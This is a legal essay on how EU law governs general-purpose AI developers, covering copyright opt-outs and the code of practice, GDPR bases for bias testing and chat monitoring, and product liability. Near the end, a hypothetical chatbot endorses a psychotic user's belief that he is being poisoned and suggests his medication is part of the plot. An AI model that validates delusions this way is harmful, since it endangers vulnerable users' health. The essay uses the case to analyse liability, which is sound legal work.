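Article 4(3) of the directive lets rightsholders reserve their works "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. Recital 18 gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples, but does not specify whether a sentence in ordinary German, which a simple crawler cannot read, is machine-readable.

Two Hamburg courts have differed on whether a reservation of rights in plain language is machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency whose terms forbade automated access. In September 2024 the regional court ruled for LAION under the separate exception for scientific research, but remarked that a plain-language reservation might well count, since modern software can interpret it. The higher regional court upheld the result in December 2025, but found that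 the reservation was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy. A court might accept a reservation with the same wording today.

The code of practice starts with robots.txt, a text file that every crawler can already read. In it, a website's operator lists crawlers by name and the pages they should not fetch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has standardised the format. Signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow the file. The AI Office can check this almost mechanically by comparing the pages a crawler fetched with the pages the operator excluded.

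Robots.txt and a copyright reservation don't cover the same things. Websites use the file to ask crawlers not to fetch their pages, and it has no bearing on what a company may do with a page it already holds. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but stay out of training has to identify and block every training crawler by name. Only the site's operator can edit the file, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a magazine's website can't use it to reserve her rights, even though the right to make the reservation is hers. A library may also block all crawlers to save bandwidth, in which case an AI company that follows the file can't collect the library's nineteenth-century novels, although their copyright expired long ago.

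Signatories also commit to following other machine-readable protocols that a recognised standards organisation has adopted, or that are state-of-the-art, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions that the EU facilitates. The Commission began looking for such protocols with a consultation that closed on 23 January 2026. According to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026), the Commission planned to publish a list and revise it at least every two years. The first workshop, in June, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) said there was still no agreed standard and that developers did not respect existing tools, including robots.txt.

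The photographer's position depends on which method she picks:

| Her reservation | Must a signatory follow it under Measure 1.3? | Does it count under copyright law? |
|---|---|---|
| A robots.txt rule that blocks Aldwin's crawler | Yes | Probably, if she runs the site |
| A general "no AI training" rule in robots.txt | Unclear while the IETF has not adopted one | Probably |
| Metadata inside the image file | Only if a standards body or the EU process has accepted the format | Probably, if common software can read it |
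| A sentence in the website's terms of use | No | Disputed |

The general rule became a real prospect on 30 October 2026, when Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a few lines of robots.txt that would refuse AI training to all crawlers at once (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic employee, wrote the proposal. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which has no formal standing at the IETF, but the four companies have promised to support it by 2027, and Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice. If so, four large developers will have done more than the Commission's workshops to fix the form of a reservation, and they will also have chosen its scope. The proposal covers training, but not the use of pages to answer a user's question or to build a search index.

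Measure 1.3 leaves rightsholders free to reserve their works in any appropriate manner. Aldwin therefore knows what the AI Office will accept as a working policy, and the photographer's terms of use may still be a valid reservation. It is reasonable for a regulator to stop there, but this leaves Aldwin exposed. If the Court of Justice accepts plain-language reservations, a company that followed only robots.txt will have infringed copyright. It may also have breached Article 53(1)(c), which requires providers to identify and comply with all reservations under Article 4(3), not only the ones in the code. Aldwin also has a data protection reason to respect blocked sites. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EDPB recommends doing so.

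### Preventing infringing outputs

Suppose a user asks Aldwin's chatbot for the lyrics of a current hit song, and the chatbot prints all three verses because they appeared many times in its training data. The copyright directives do not require an AI developer to install a filter. A court would ask whether someone made an unlawful copy and, if so, whether it was the user or Aldwin.

Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content, and to banning infringing uses in their terms. Both commitments apply even if another company builds the product that people use. Developers of open-source models may warn users in the documentation instead of prohibiting infringing uses, since a prohibition could conflict with the open licence, but they still commit to the safeguards.

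A typical safeguard compares each answer with an index of the training text and blocks long identical passages. It would block the three verses, but the comparison doesn't show whether Aldwin has a licence for the song, or whether the user is a critic entitled to quote two lines. Because the measure includes the words "in an infringing manner", a signatory that let the critic's quotation through would still comply with it.

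Later court decisions suggest that the measure has some basis in existing law. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court held that the model stored the lyrics, since simple prompts produced them almost word for word, and that this storage was a reproduction. It found that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because the exception permits copying for analysis but not the lasting retention of whole works. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the answers. The judgment was not final when issued.

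According to *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on Advocate General Szpunar's opinion, a chatbot provider is liable for infringing uses of press articles if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. If the Court agrees, safeguards like those in Measure 1.4 of the code will help decide whether a provider is liable under copyright law. Complying with the measure will be useful evidence in court but not a complete defence, because a filter could be "proportionate" for a small company and still be ineffective.

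The measure also covers only outputs that reproduce *training* content, whereas *Like Company* is about articles that a chatbot fetches from the web while it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Aldwin could fetch this morning's newspaper article and repeat most of it without breaking Measure 1.4, because the model was never trained on it. For fetched articles, Szpunar proposes asking whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, and whether the answer reuses its wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. These tests are sensible for a judge comparing one article with one answer, but much less suited to a regulator supervising a service that answers millions of questions a day.

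The AI Office can still enforce Measure 1.4 without acting as a copyright court. It could enter the first lines of five hundred recent songs and count how often Aldwin's model supplies the rest. If the model did so four hundred times, the office could conclude that the safeguards were poor without ruling on any one song. Recital 108 would not prevent this, because it restricts the review of training data and the test examines outputs. Only borderline material, such as parody, short quotations and images that merely resemble a photograph, would be difficult to judge, and the office can leave those cases to the courts.

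### What a provider gains by signing

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories would have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, while other providers might receive more requests for information. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission confirmed in an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

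None of this helps Aldwin against the photographer, who can sue whether it signed or not.

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have less reason to hurry. The AI Office can enforce the rules against new models from August 2026, but against existing ones only from August 2027, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025).

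The Commission's power to give the code "general validity" by implementing act would have been a stronger tool, but the Digital Omnibus removed it. The older wording of Article 56(6), which the EU AI Act's *Article 56* page still shows, did not define the term. It might have meant that every provider had to follow the code, including Measure 1.5, even if it had refused to sign, or only that every provider could rely on the code throughout the EU. Under either reading, the photographer's rights would have stayed the same, because an implementing act under the AI Act cannot amend a copyright directive.

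With that power gone, the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result, after taking the "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may still set binding common rules for the same duties by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. It can't easily do this while its own favourable opinion stands, but the European Union's amendment also requires regular monitoring of the code, so the opinion could change. If the Commission then adopted a common rule on robots.txt, the rule would also bind companies that haven't signed the code.

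### Who objected, and how the Commission answered

Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), researchers at the European Parliament, wrote in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that the code was "at the centre of heated discussions". Most of the largest American and European developers signed it, but Meta did not. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act, but he did not point to a particular copyright measure. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright chapter an overreach and signed only the chapter on safety and security.

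The complaint procedure in Measure 1.5 is the most likely overreach, because it is the hardest measure to derive from the AI Act. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 stay close to the text of the copyright directive. Measure 1.4 adds a duty, but Article 53(1)(c) of the Act asks for a policy to comply with copyright law as a whole, and a chatbot's answers can infringe copyright as much as its training can. The objection to Measure 1.5 is weak as long as signing the code is voluntary, because xAI can show in some other way that it has an adequate copyright policy. The objection would become a good one if the AI Office began to treat the lack of a complaint procedure as a breach in itself.

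The trade group CCIA, which represents large technology companies, objects to what the Commission did after the code was finished. In *Copyright & AI* (2026), Boniface de Champris argues that the Commission is not a standards body, may only facilitate discussions, and would exceed its mandate if it imposed opt-out protocols. He also complains that it excluded technology trade associations from the workshops. Of the seven methods under discussion, he is most worried about TDMRep, which French publishers developed in a World Wide Web Consortium community group but which is not an official standard, and metadata attached to individual files, which people can alter and websites routinely strip out.

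De Champris is right about the wording of the code. Measure 1.3 requires general agreement, so a list published over the developers' objections would not bind signatories under that measure. His argument is weaker when applied to the Act, because the AI Office still has to decide whether a provider identifies and complies with rights reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". It can conclude in a particular case that ignoring a widely used protocol falls short. It would then have to defend that conclusion in court with evidence about the protocol, and the provider could properly cite the technical weaknesses de Champris describes in its defence.

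Rightsholders had the opposite complaint. In July 2025 about forty organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers said that the code and its accompanying documents did not deliver what the AI Act had promised them. They had some reason to be disappointed, because an earlier draft would have required signatories to find out whether datasets they obtained from others had been collected in compliance with robots.txt. The final text only notes that copyright law continues to apply to such data. If Aldwin buys its training images from a company that ignored the photographer's reservation of rights, she may have a claim against both companies, but Aldwin has still complied with Measure 1.3.

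The European Parliament largely sided with rightsholders in its resolution of 10 March 2026, which described existing EU law as insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and for dealing with infringements. In its reply, the European Commission was careful about the limits of its own powers. It said the meaning of a reservation under Article 4(3) would "ultimately be a matter for the Court of Justice". The Commission would help the parties agree on technical solutions, and the AI Office would supervise all providers under Article 53, whether or not they had signed the code. The Commission would also review the copyright directive, study ways to prevent infringing outputs, and look into a register where rightsholders could deposit digital fingerprints of their works. Creative Commons, which wants more room for public-interest research, also supports an EU register.

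A register would solve the problem of the magazine's robots.txt, since the fingerprint would identify the photograph wherever it appeared. But it would also put a public body in charge of a system with legal consequences for copyright, and I doubt the AI Act is a sufficient basis for that. The review of the copyright directive is the better place to consider a register.

### What Like Company v Google may leave open

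The Commission based its reply to Parliament on the expectation that the Court of Justice would soon interpret the mining exception in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). The Court's Grand Chamber heard the case on the day of Parliament's vote, according to Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller. The judgment is still pending and, given the Advocate General's opinion of 3 November 2026, may not meet the Commission's expectation.

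Like Company runs Hungarian news websites. It claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. A court near Budapest referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Szpunar advises the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible. There is no evidence that Google used these articles for training, and press publishers' special right covers only the online use of their publications, which in his view does not include training.

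He answered the training questions anyway. He considers that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, he treats training as involving acts of reproduction, so developers need the exception. He concludes that the three-step test does not narrow it. That test, from international copyright law, allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026) focused on the chatbot's answers, where Google may lose. On training, the opinion is mostly good news for developers, though he warns that some of these views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

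His view of training can be reconciled with the Munich judgment. The court objected to a model that kept whole song texts in retrievable form, and that objection is compatible with a general permission to train. But a developer cannot know in advance which texts its model will retain, so if both applied, Aldwin would be free to train but liable for some of the results.

An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, though the Court often follows such opinions. If it follows this one, the judgment will cover retrieved news articles but not rights reservations. The AI Office would have to keep judging, without the Court's guidance, whether Aldwin's policy handles the photographer's terms of use correctly, until a national court asks the Court about Article 4(3) in a case that depends on the answer.

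## Data protection and the personal data that safety work needs

Unlike copyright, data protection has regulators that could disagree with the AI Office. Every member state has at least one, and each can order a company to stop processing personal data. Yet the AI Act gives companies reasons to process more of it. Aldwin needs information about people to find out whether its products treat disabled people worse, or whether someone is using the chatbot to plan an attack.

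### Three tasks and the GDPR question in each

Testing for bias can require sensitive data. Aldwin's program for ranking job applicants might give lower scores to people whose careers were interrupted by illness, and Aldwin has to know which applicants were ill to measure that. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless one of its exceptions applies. Aldwin therefore has to find an exception that covers its bias test. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company that checks whether its program favours men needs only an ordinary legal basis.

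Detecting misuse means storing and scanning chats. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and most of them don't fit this work. For example, Aldwin is unlikely to get consent from the people it wants to catch. In practice, it has to rely on either a legal obligation or its own legitimate interests.

Training on scraped pages puts personal data into the model. Although this training is not itself safety work, a developer must handle that data again to stop the model from reciting home addresses. The pages Aldwin copied mention millions of people who have never heard of the company. The data protection questions are whether Aldwin's interest in training outweighs these people's interests and whether it collected more data than it needed.

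The legislature answered the bias question in the AI Act and left the other two questions to the GDPR and the authorities that enforce it.

### What Article 4a permits

Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus on AI inserted in July 2026, makes one exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, for detecting and correcting bias. The GDPR lets the EU or a member state create such an exception by law for reasons of substantial public interest (Article 9(2)(g)). Without Article 4a, Aldwin would probably have to ask each applicant for explicit consent, which people hoping for a job are rarely free to refuse.

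The original Act had a narrower version in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. It never took effect, because the Omnibus deleted it on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Article 4a(1) keeps the permission for those providers, and Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer that uses Aldwin's ranking program can now run its own tests, and Aldwin can test its chatbot and the model it runs on.

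Article 4a already applies because it was moved to another chapter, whereas the duty to test a hiring program for bias starts in December 2027. Recital 9 of the European Union's Omnibus explains that providers should be able to prepare for that duty lawfully.

Anyone who relies on the article has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
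- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the company applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can get at it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
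- Its GDPR records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The first condition will exclude many tests of chatbots. Aldwin can write a thousand pairs of questions that differ only in the user's stated religion and compare the answers, without using data about any real person. The ranking program is more likely to meet the condition, because it may give people lower scores for a postcode or school that correlates with ethnic origin, and invented CVs are unlikely to reproduce that pattern.

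Under the fourth condition, if the employer finds that the program disadvantages people with a chronic illness, it can give Aldwin the overall result but not the health data behind it. It is unclear whether an outside auditor working under contract counts as an "other party". The GDPR's definition of a third party excludes contractors who process data on a company's behalf, but Article 4a uses different words.

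Article 4a(2) covers only bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The paragraph also states that it creates no duty to test. This matters because testing needs a legal basis under Article 6 as well as an exception to Article 9. From December 2027 Aldwin can say that the law obliges it to test the ranking program. For the chatbot, the law only permits testing, so Aldwin will normally have to rely on legitimate interests and weigh them against the interests of the people concerned.

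No regulator could have made this change. The AI Office might have called bias testing desirable in guidelines, but exceptions to the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR can come only from the GDPR itself or from a law that it allows for. Parliament and the Council changed the law themselves and amended the savings clause in Article 2(7) of the AI Act to match.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

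The Commission had proposed a looser text in November 2025. It would have let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where "necessary", and everyone else where "necessary and proportionate". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension in principle, accepting that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that undetected bias may harm more people than testing for it does. But they worried that companies could abuse the rule by labelling almost any use of health data a bias test.

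| What the EDPB and the EDPS recommended | What the legislature adopted |
|---|---|
| Strict necessity for everyone who relies on the article | "Strictly necessary" in both paragraphs |
| For systems that are not high-risk, only cases where the bias poses a sufficiently serious risk | A limit to three kinds of harmful bias, without a threshold of seriousness |
| Examples, in a recital, of ordinary systems whose bias would justify the use of sensitive data | One example: tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
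| Clear wording on whether "may" signals a duty or only a permission | "May" stays, with a sentence ruling out a duty |

They got most of what they wanted. The most valuable part is the return to strict necessity, because it requires the company to show that nothing milder would work. The lack of a threshold for how serious the bias must be matters less than it seems to, because a bias that leads to unlawful discrimination is serious almost by definition. However, "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could cover a lot of trivial unfairness.

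The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that supervising processing under Article 4a would fall "first and foremost" to data protection authorities. EDPB chair Anu Talus said in a statement on the *114th Plenary meeting* (2026) that the authorities "must maintain a central role". Article 4a does not name a supervisor, but the structure of the law mostly supports this view. If Aldwin fails to delete the applicants' health data, it loses the exception and breaches Article 9 of the GDPR, which the Irish authority enforces.

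For high-risk systems, however, the amended Article 10(1) makes Article 4a(1) one of the criteria that a provider's data sets must meet. Once the high-risk rules apply, whoever supervises the ranking program under the AI Act will therefore be able to check the six conditions too. This kind of reference to data protection law would justify an incidental finding under the reasoning in *Meta*, which also suggests that the AI regulator should follow any decision the Irish authority has already made. No such provision exists for the chatbot, so the data protection authority would be almost the only regulator able to check the conditions there.

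### Can a voluntary commitment be a legal obligation?

The law is less clear on misuse. Suppose Aldwin has signed the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. Aldwin scans every chat for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon and stores the ones it flags. A user in Berlin asks what legal basis Aldwin has for this.

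Aldwin would prefer to rely on a legal obligation, the basis in Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR. It would then not have to weigh its interests against hers, and she could not object to the scanning or have the data erased while the obligation lasts. If it relies on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), it has to weigh them. If she then objects on grounds relating to her situation, it must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue, which it often could where weapons are concerned.

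Signing the code cannot by itself put Aldwin under a legal obligation. Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires the obligation to come from EU or national law, and Aldwin was free not to sign. If a voluntary promise were enough, an industry could exempt itself from the balancing test by agreeing on a code.

Aldwin's better argument relies on Article 55 of the AI Act rather than the code. Article 55 is binding law and requires Aldwin to mitigate systemic risks and track serious incidents, but it does not mention chats. According to the GDPR's recitals, a law that serves as a legal basis should be clear, precise and foreseeable in its application, but the duty to "mitigate systemic risks" leaves almost every choice to the company.

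The closest guidance concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 7 lets online platforms look for illegal content on their own initiative without losing their protection from liability. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, reports that the EDPB considers legitimate interests the most appropriate legal basis for these searches, because the DSA does not require them. The exception is a search that another law requires, and the EDPB's example is the copyright directive, which obliges content-sharing platforms to act against unlicensed use of protected works. By the same reasoning, Aldwin would rely on legitimate interests for any processing it does only because it signed the code.

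Article 28 of the DSA is more helpful to Aldwin. It requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security, which is hardly more precise than Article 55 of the AI Act. In the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, the EDPB nevertheless accepts that this duty can serve as a legal obligation if the platform shows that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It adds that platforms should avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and should not rely on Article 28 alone to store a user's age permanently.

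An open-ended safety duty can therefore be a legal basis, but only for the least intrusive way of fulfilling it. The closest parallel to Article 55 is the duty of very large platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. The EDPB says that the GDPR's data minimisation principle can help to reduce these risks, and that a platform that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) says that the DSA is no "free pass to process personal data" and that all processing it prompts still needs a valid basis in the GDPR.

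Applied to Aldwin, this reasoning gives different answers for different parts of its monitoring:

- If a user has caused a serious incident with the chatbot, Aldwin can keep the relevant chats as a legal obligation. Article 55 tells it to document such incidents, and it can't do so without the record.
- Scanning all chats for attempts to build weapons is arguable. Aldwin would have to show that a filter that blocks dangerous answers and stores nothing would not be enough.
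- Scanning for spam or petty fraud has no basis in Article 55, because those are not systemic risks. Aldwin has to rely on legitimate interests.
- Keeping every chat for five years in case it proves useful would probably fail under either basis.

The code still has some value as evidence. If most large developers monitor inputs in a certain way, Aldwin can point to that when it argues that its own monitoring is necessary. It should probably rely on legitimate interests for routine scanning. If it relied on a legal obligation instead and an authority later rejected that basis, it would have to fall back on legitimate interests without having properly assessed whether they apply.

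A chatbot provider cannot easily rely on legitimate interests, though. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The interplay between the GDPR and DSA* quotes the EDPB's view that detecting illegal content is a legitimate interest, "in particular where such content can be disseminated to the public". Most conversations with Aldwin's chatbot are not shared beyond the user, so that argument is weaker for them. People also tell chatbots things they would not post on a platform, so their interests weigh more heavily in the balancing test.

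The stored chats also contain sensitive data, and neither basis in Article 6 lifts Article 9's ban on processing it. In *Meta* the Court of Justice held that where a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 4a for detecting misuse. Aldwin can ask users for explicit consent when they sign up, and it may keep particular chats to establish or defend legal claims, but neither option covers a general scan very well. This looks like an oversight in the Act, which encourages abuse detection but leaves the company to find an exception to the ban.

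In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses part of the problem by listing "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which a company does not need to carry out the balancing test. Scanning a British user's chats about making a weapon would be covered if it were necessary. The EU could pass a similar law, but the AI Office can't create the same exemption by adding a measure to the code.

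### What authorities tell model developers

The basic text on training is Opinion 28/2024, which the EDPB adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It does not treat every trained model as anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, a developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting someone's personal data from it, or of getting that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If Aldwin's chatbot can be made to produce a private person's telephone number from a scraped page, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the training data.

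The EDPB also accepted that a legitimate interest can justify both developing and using a model if the interest is lawful and clearly stated, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The Commission later proposed writing this into the GDPR. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), the two bodies replied that a special provision did not appear necessary because the EDPB had already confirmed the point.

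The most far-reaching part of Opinion 28/2024 concerns models that a developer trained unlawfully. A data protection authority may fine the developer, restrict the processing, order the deletion of part of the data set or, in some cases, order the deletion of the model itself. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer obtained the data. Aldwin could satisfy the AI Office on every point in the AI Act and still have to delete its model if the Irish data protection authority orders it, and both regulators would be acting within their mandates.

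In July 2026 the EDPB published more detailed advice in the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the consultation on the draft closed on 30 October. The draft covers private companies that scrape pages themselves, hire someone to do it or reuse data that another organisation has scraped. It does not cover data brokers that do not train models.

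The EDPB advises that, before collecting anything, a developer should consider whether synthetic data would be enough, define what to collect, and filter out categories of data and types of site that it does not need. After collection, it should remove, anonymise or pseudonymise personal data where it can. To keep data accurate, the EDPB recommends using reliable sources and date-stamping the data. Developers need not notify each person individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. They must still publish detailed notices, as Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* points out, and help people exercise their rights, including by opting out before collection. Reed Smith adds that consent is generally not workable at this scale.

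Sensitive data is the main legal weakness of any large scrape, because a developer can't collect billions of pages without including information about people's health or religion. The EDPB suggests that a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice, *GC and Others* (C-136/17), may help. The Court held that the ban on sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so it does not have to check every page in advance but must act on requests to remove links. By analogy, a developer that takes real steps to keep sensitive data out would not breach the ban each time it collects some anyway.

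The analogy with search engines is useful but imperfect. A search engine links to a page and can remove the link the next day, whereas a developer chooses which pages to copy and cannot easily remove what a model has learned from them. The EDPB limits the argument to data that a developer collects incidentally, and it calls for case-by-case analysis. That caution seems right, though it gives Aldwin little certainty.

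Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting such difficulties but complains that it does not always adjust its requirements to them. The EDPB accepts, for instance, that some of the assessments belong partly to other authorities and courts. Copyright is the obvious example. An interest has to be lawful to be legitimate, so the Irish authority might be able to reject Aldwin's legitimate interest if its copying infringed copyright. That would require an incidental finding on copyright law, and the authority, like the AI Office, has good reason to leave doubtful cases to the courts.

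The UK Information Commissioner's Office reached a similar view on scraping in December 2024. It concluded that legitimate interests were the only lawful basis available for training on scraped data, given developers' practices at the time. It also warned that developers who tell people too little about how their data is used are likely to fail the balancing test.

### Avoiding sites that oppose scraping

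The EDPB's draft advice also covers sites that "clearly oppose the scraping of their content" by technical means such as robots.txt, ai.txt (a similar file for AI crawlers) or a CAPTCHA. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* quotes this passage. Zyte, which sells scraping services, says developers "must" exclude these sites, but the EDPB's summary lists exclusion as one of several measures a developer could take. Opinion 28/2024 had already mentioned exclusion as a way to reduce the effect on people in the balancing test. The draft also makes it part of data minimisation, the rule that a company may process only the data it needs.

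Data minimisation is the less convincing of the two grounds. It depends on what the developer needs, and a site's objection does not make its data less useful for training. A forum may block crawlers, for example, because it wants to sell its users' posts to an AI company. The EDPB could answer that a developer with billions of other pages does not need that site's pages, which is true for most sites. That argument is weaker for a small language whose speakers mostly write on two or three sites.

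The signal fits better in the balancing test, which takes account of what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that, in the EDPB's view, people may now know that others reuse what they publish, but their expectations vary with the type of site and its defences against scraping. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons concludes that others can't justify scraping a platform that clearly opposes AI training merely by saying that the content was public. Few people have ever looked at a robots.txt file, so it is weak evidence of what a user expected. A login wall is stronger evidence, since everyone who posts behind one has seen it.

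The signal also has different effects in copyright law and data protection law. Suppose the photographer suing Aldwin took a portrait of her neighbour and published it on her own site, with a robots.txt rule that blocks Aldwin's crawler.

| | The photographer's copyright | The neighbour's personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Whose objection is it? | Her own | The photographer's, although the data is the neighbour's |
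| What if Aldwin ignores the rule? | It probably can't use the mining exception, so the copying infringes unless she has given permission | The rule counts against Aldwin in the balancing test and under minimisation |
| What if there is no rule? | Aldwin may mine the picture if it has lawful access | Aldwin still needs a legal basis and has to do the balancing |
| Does a licence from the photographer solve the problem? | Yes | No |
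| Who can act? | The photographer, in court | The neighbour, in court or by complaint, and the data protection authority |

A robots.txt rule is nearly decisive in copyright law but only one of several factors in data protection. Aldwin can't treat the absence of a rule as permission under the GDPR, and a licensing deal with a publisher doesn't change the data protection rights of the people in its photographs. The approach also benefits companies, because a developer that has avoided blocked sites will have reduced its GDPR risk even if the Court of Justice decides that copyright reservations need some other form.

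If Aldwin's crawler ignored robots.txt, the AI Office may conclude that the company's copyright policy failed. It does not need to add that Aldwin also breached the GDPR. The crawl records alone would not prove a breach, because the GDPR's balancing test depends on many other factors.

### Advice before a product is launched

Much of what data protection authorities tell developers never appears in guidelines or decisions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads cross-border cases involving many of the largest technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how it supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. Companies voluntarily bring it their plans before they start processing personal data, and it tries to change the design while that is still easy. It calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and distinguishes it from a formal inquiry.

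The work has grown quickly, largely because of generative AI. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* reported in May 2026 that the authority had dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services over the five years. AI now accounts for a quarter of its engagement with companies, and generative AI for 79 per cent of that. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* counts 1,222 supervision engagements in total in 2025. Of these, 498 concerned multinational technology companies, and the authority itself started 57 per cent of those. The Data Protection Commission's report has separate parts on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions.

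Early advice suits safety monitoring because Aldwin could show the authority how it scans chats, ask which legal basis the authority would accept and shorten the storage period before anyone complains. But under *Meta*, only a decision binds a competition authority, and such advice is not a decision. If the Dublin authority had told Aldwin that storing flagged chats for ninety days seemed reasonable, the AI Office might not know this and could treat ninety days as too short for tracking incidents. The AI Office would learn of the advice if it consulted the authority, so Aldwin should keep a written record of its questions and the authority's replies.

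## Product liability and consumer protection

When a chatbot injures someone, a court must decide whether the chatbot was defective, and the AI Act does not settle that question. Lawyers will still cite the AI Office's decisions, technical standards and the code of practice as evidence. The drafters wrote these documents for other purposes, and the court may give them more or less weight than the drafters intended.

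Suppose Jonas, who lives in Munich and takes medicine for a psychotic illness, talks to Aldwin's chatbot every night for three months. The chatbot agrees with his growing belief that his neighbours are poisoning him, and tells him the tablets may be part of the plot. He stops taking them and spends seven weeks in hospital. Aldwin had signed the whole code of practice, including its chapter on safety and security.

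### What a regulator's finding proves in court

The AI Office could decide that Aldwin breached Article 55 of the AI Act by failing to mitigate a systemic risk. That decision would bind Aldwin and could include a fine, but it would not establish that the chatbot was defective or that it made Jonas ill. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires courts to take account of a recall or other safety intervention by an authority. According to Recital 34, such interventions do not in themselves create a presumption of defect.

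Under EU competition law, once a national competition authority's decision that a company broke the rules is final, courts in that country must accept the breach as proven when customers sue for damages. Neither the AI Act nor the directive has such a rule. Still, a judge in Munich could hardly hold that Aldwin had complied with Article 55 while a Commission decision to the contrary stood, because only the EU courts can annul that decision. But the judge would have to decide on the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In a German collection on the directive by Danda, Gsell and colleagues, Martin Ebers asks whether the new rules will open the way to "follow-on" suits over AI, in which claimants build on a regulator's case.

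A company that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, but this presumption applies only before the authorities that enforce the Act. If a company's program for ranking job applicants follows such a standard, a court hearing a damages claim still does not have to assume that the program is safe.

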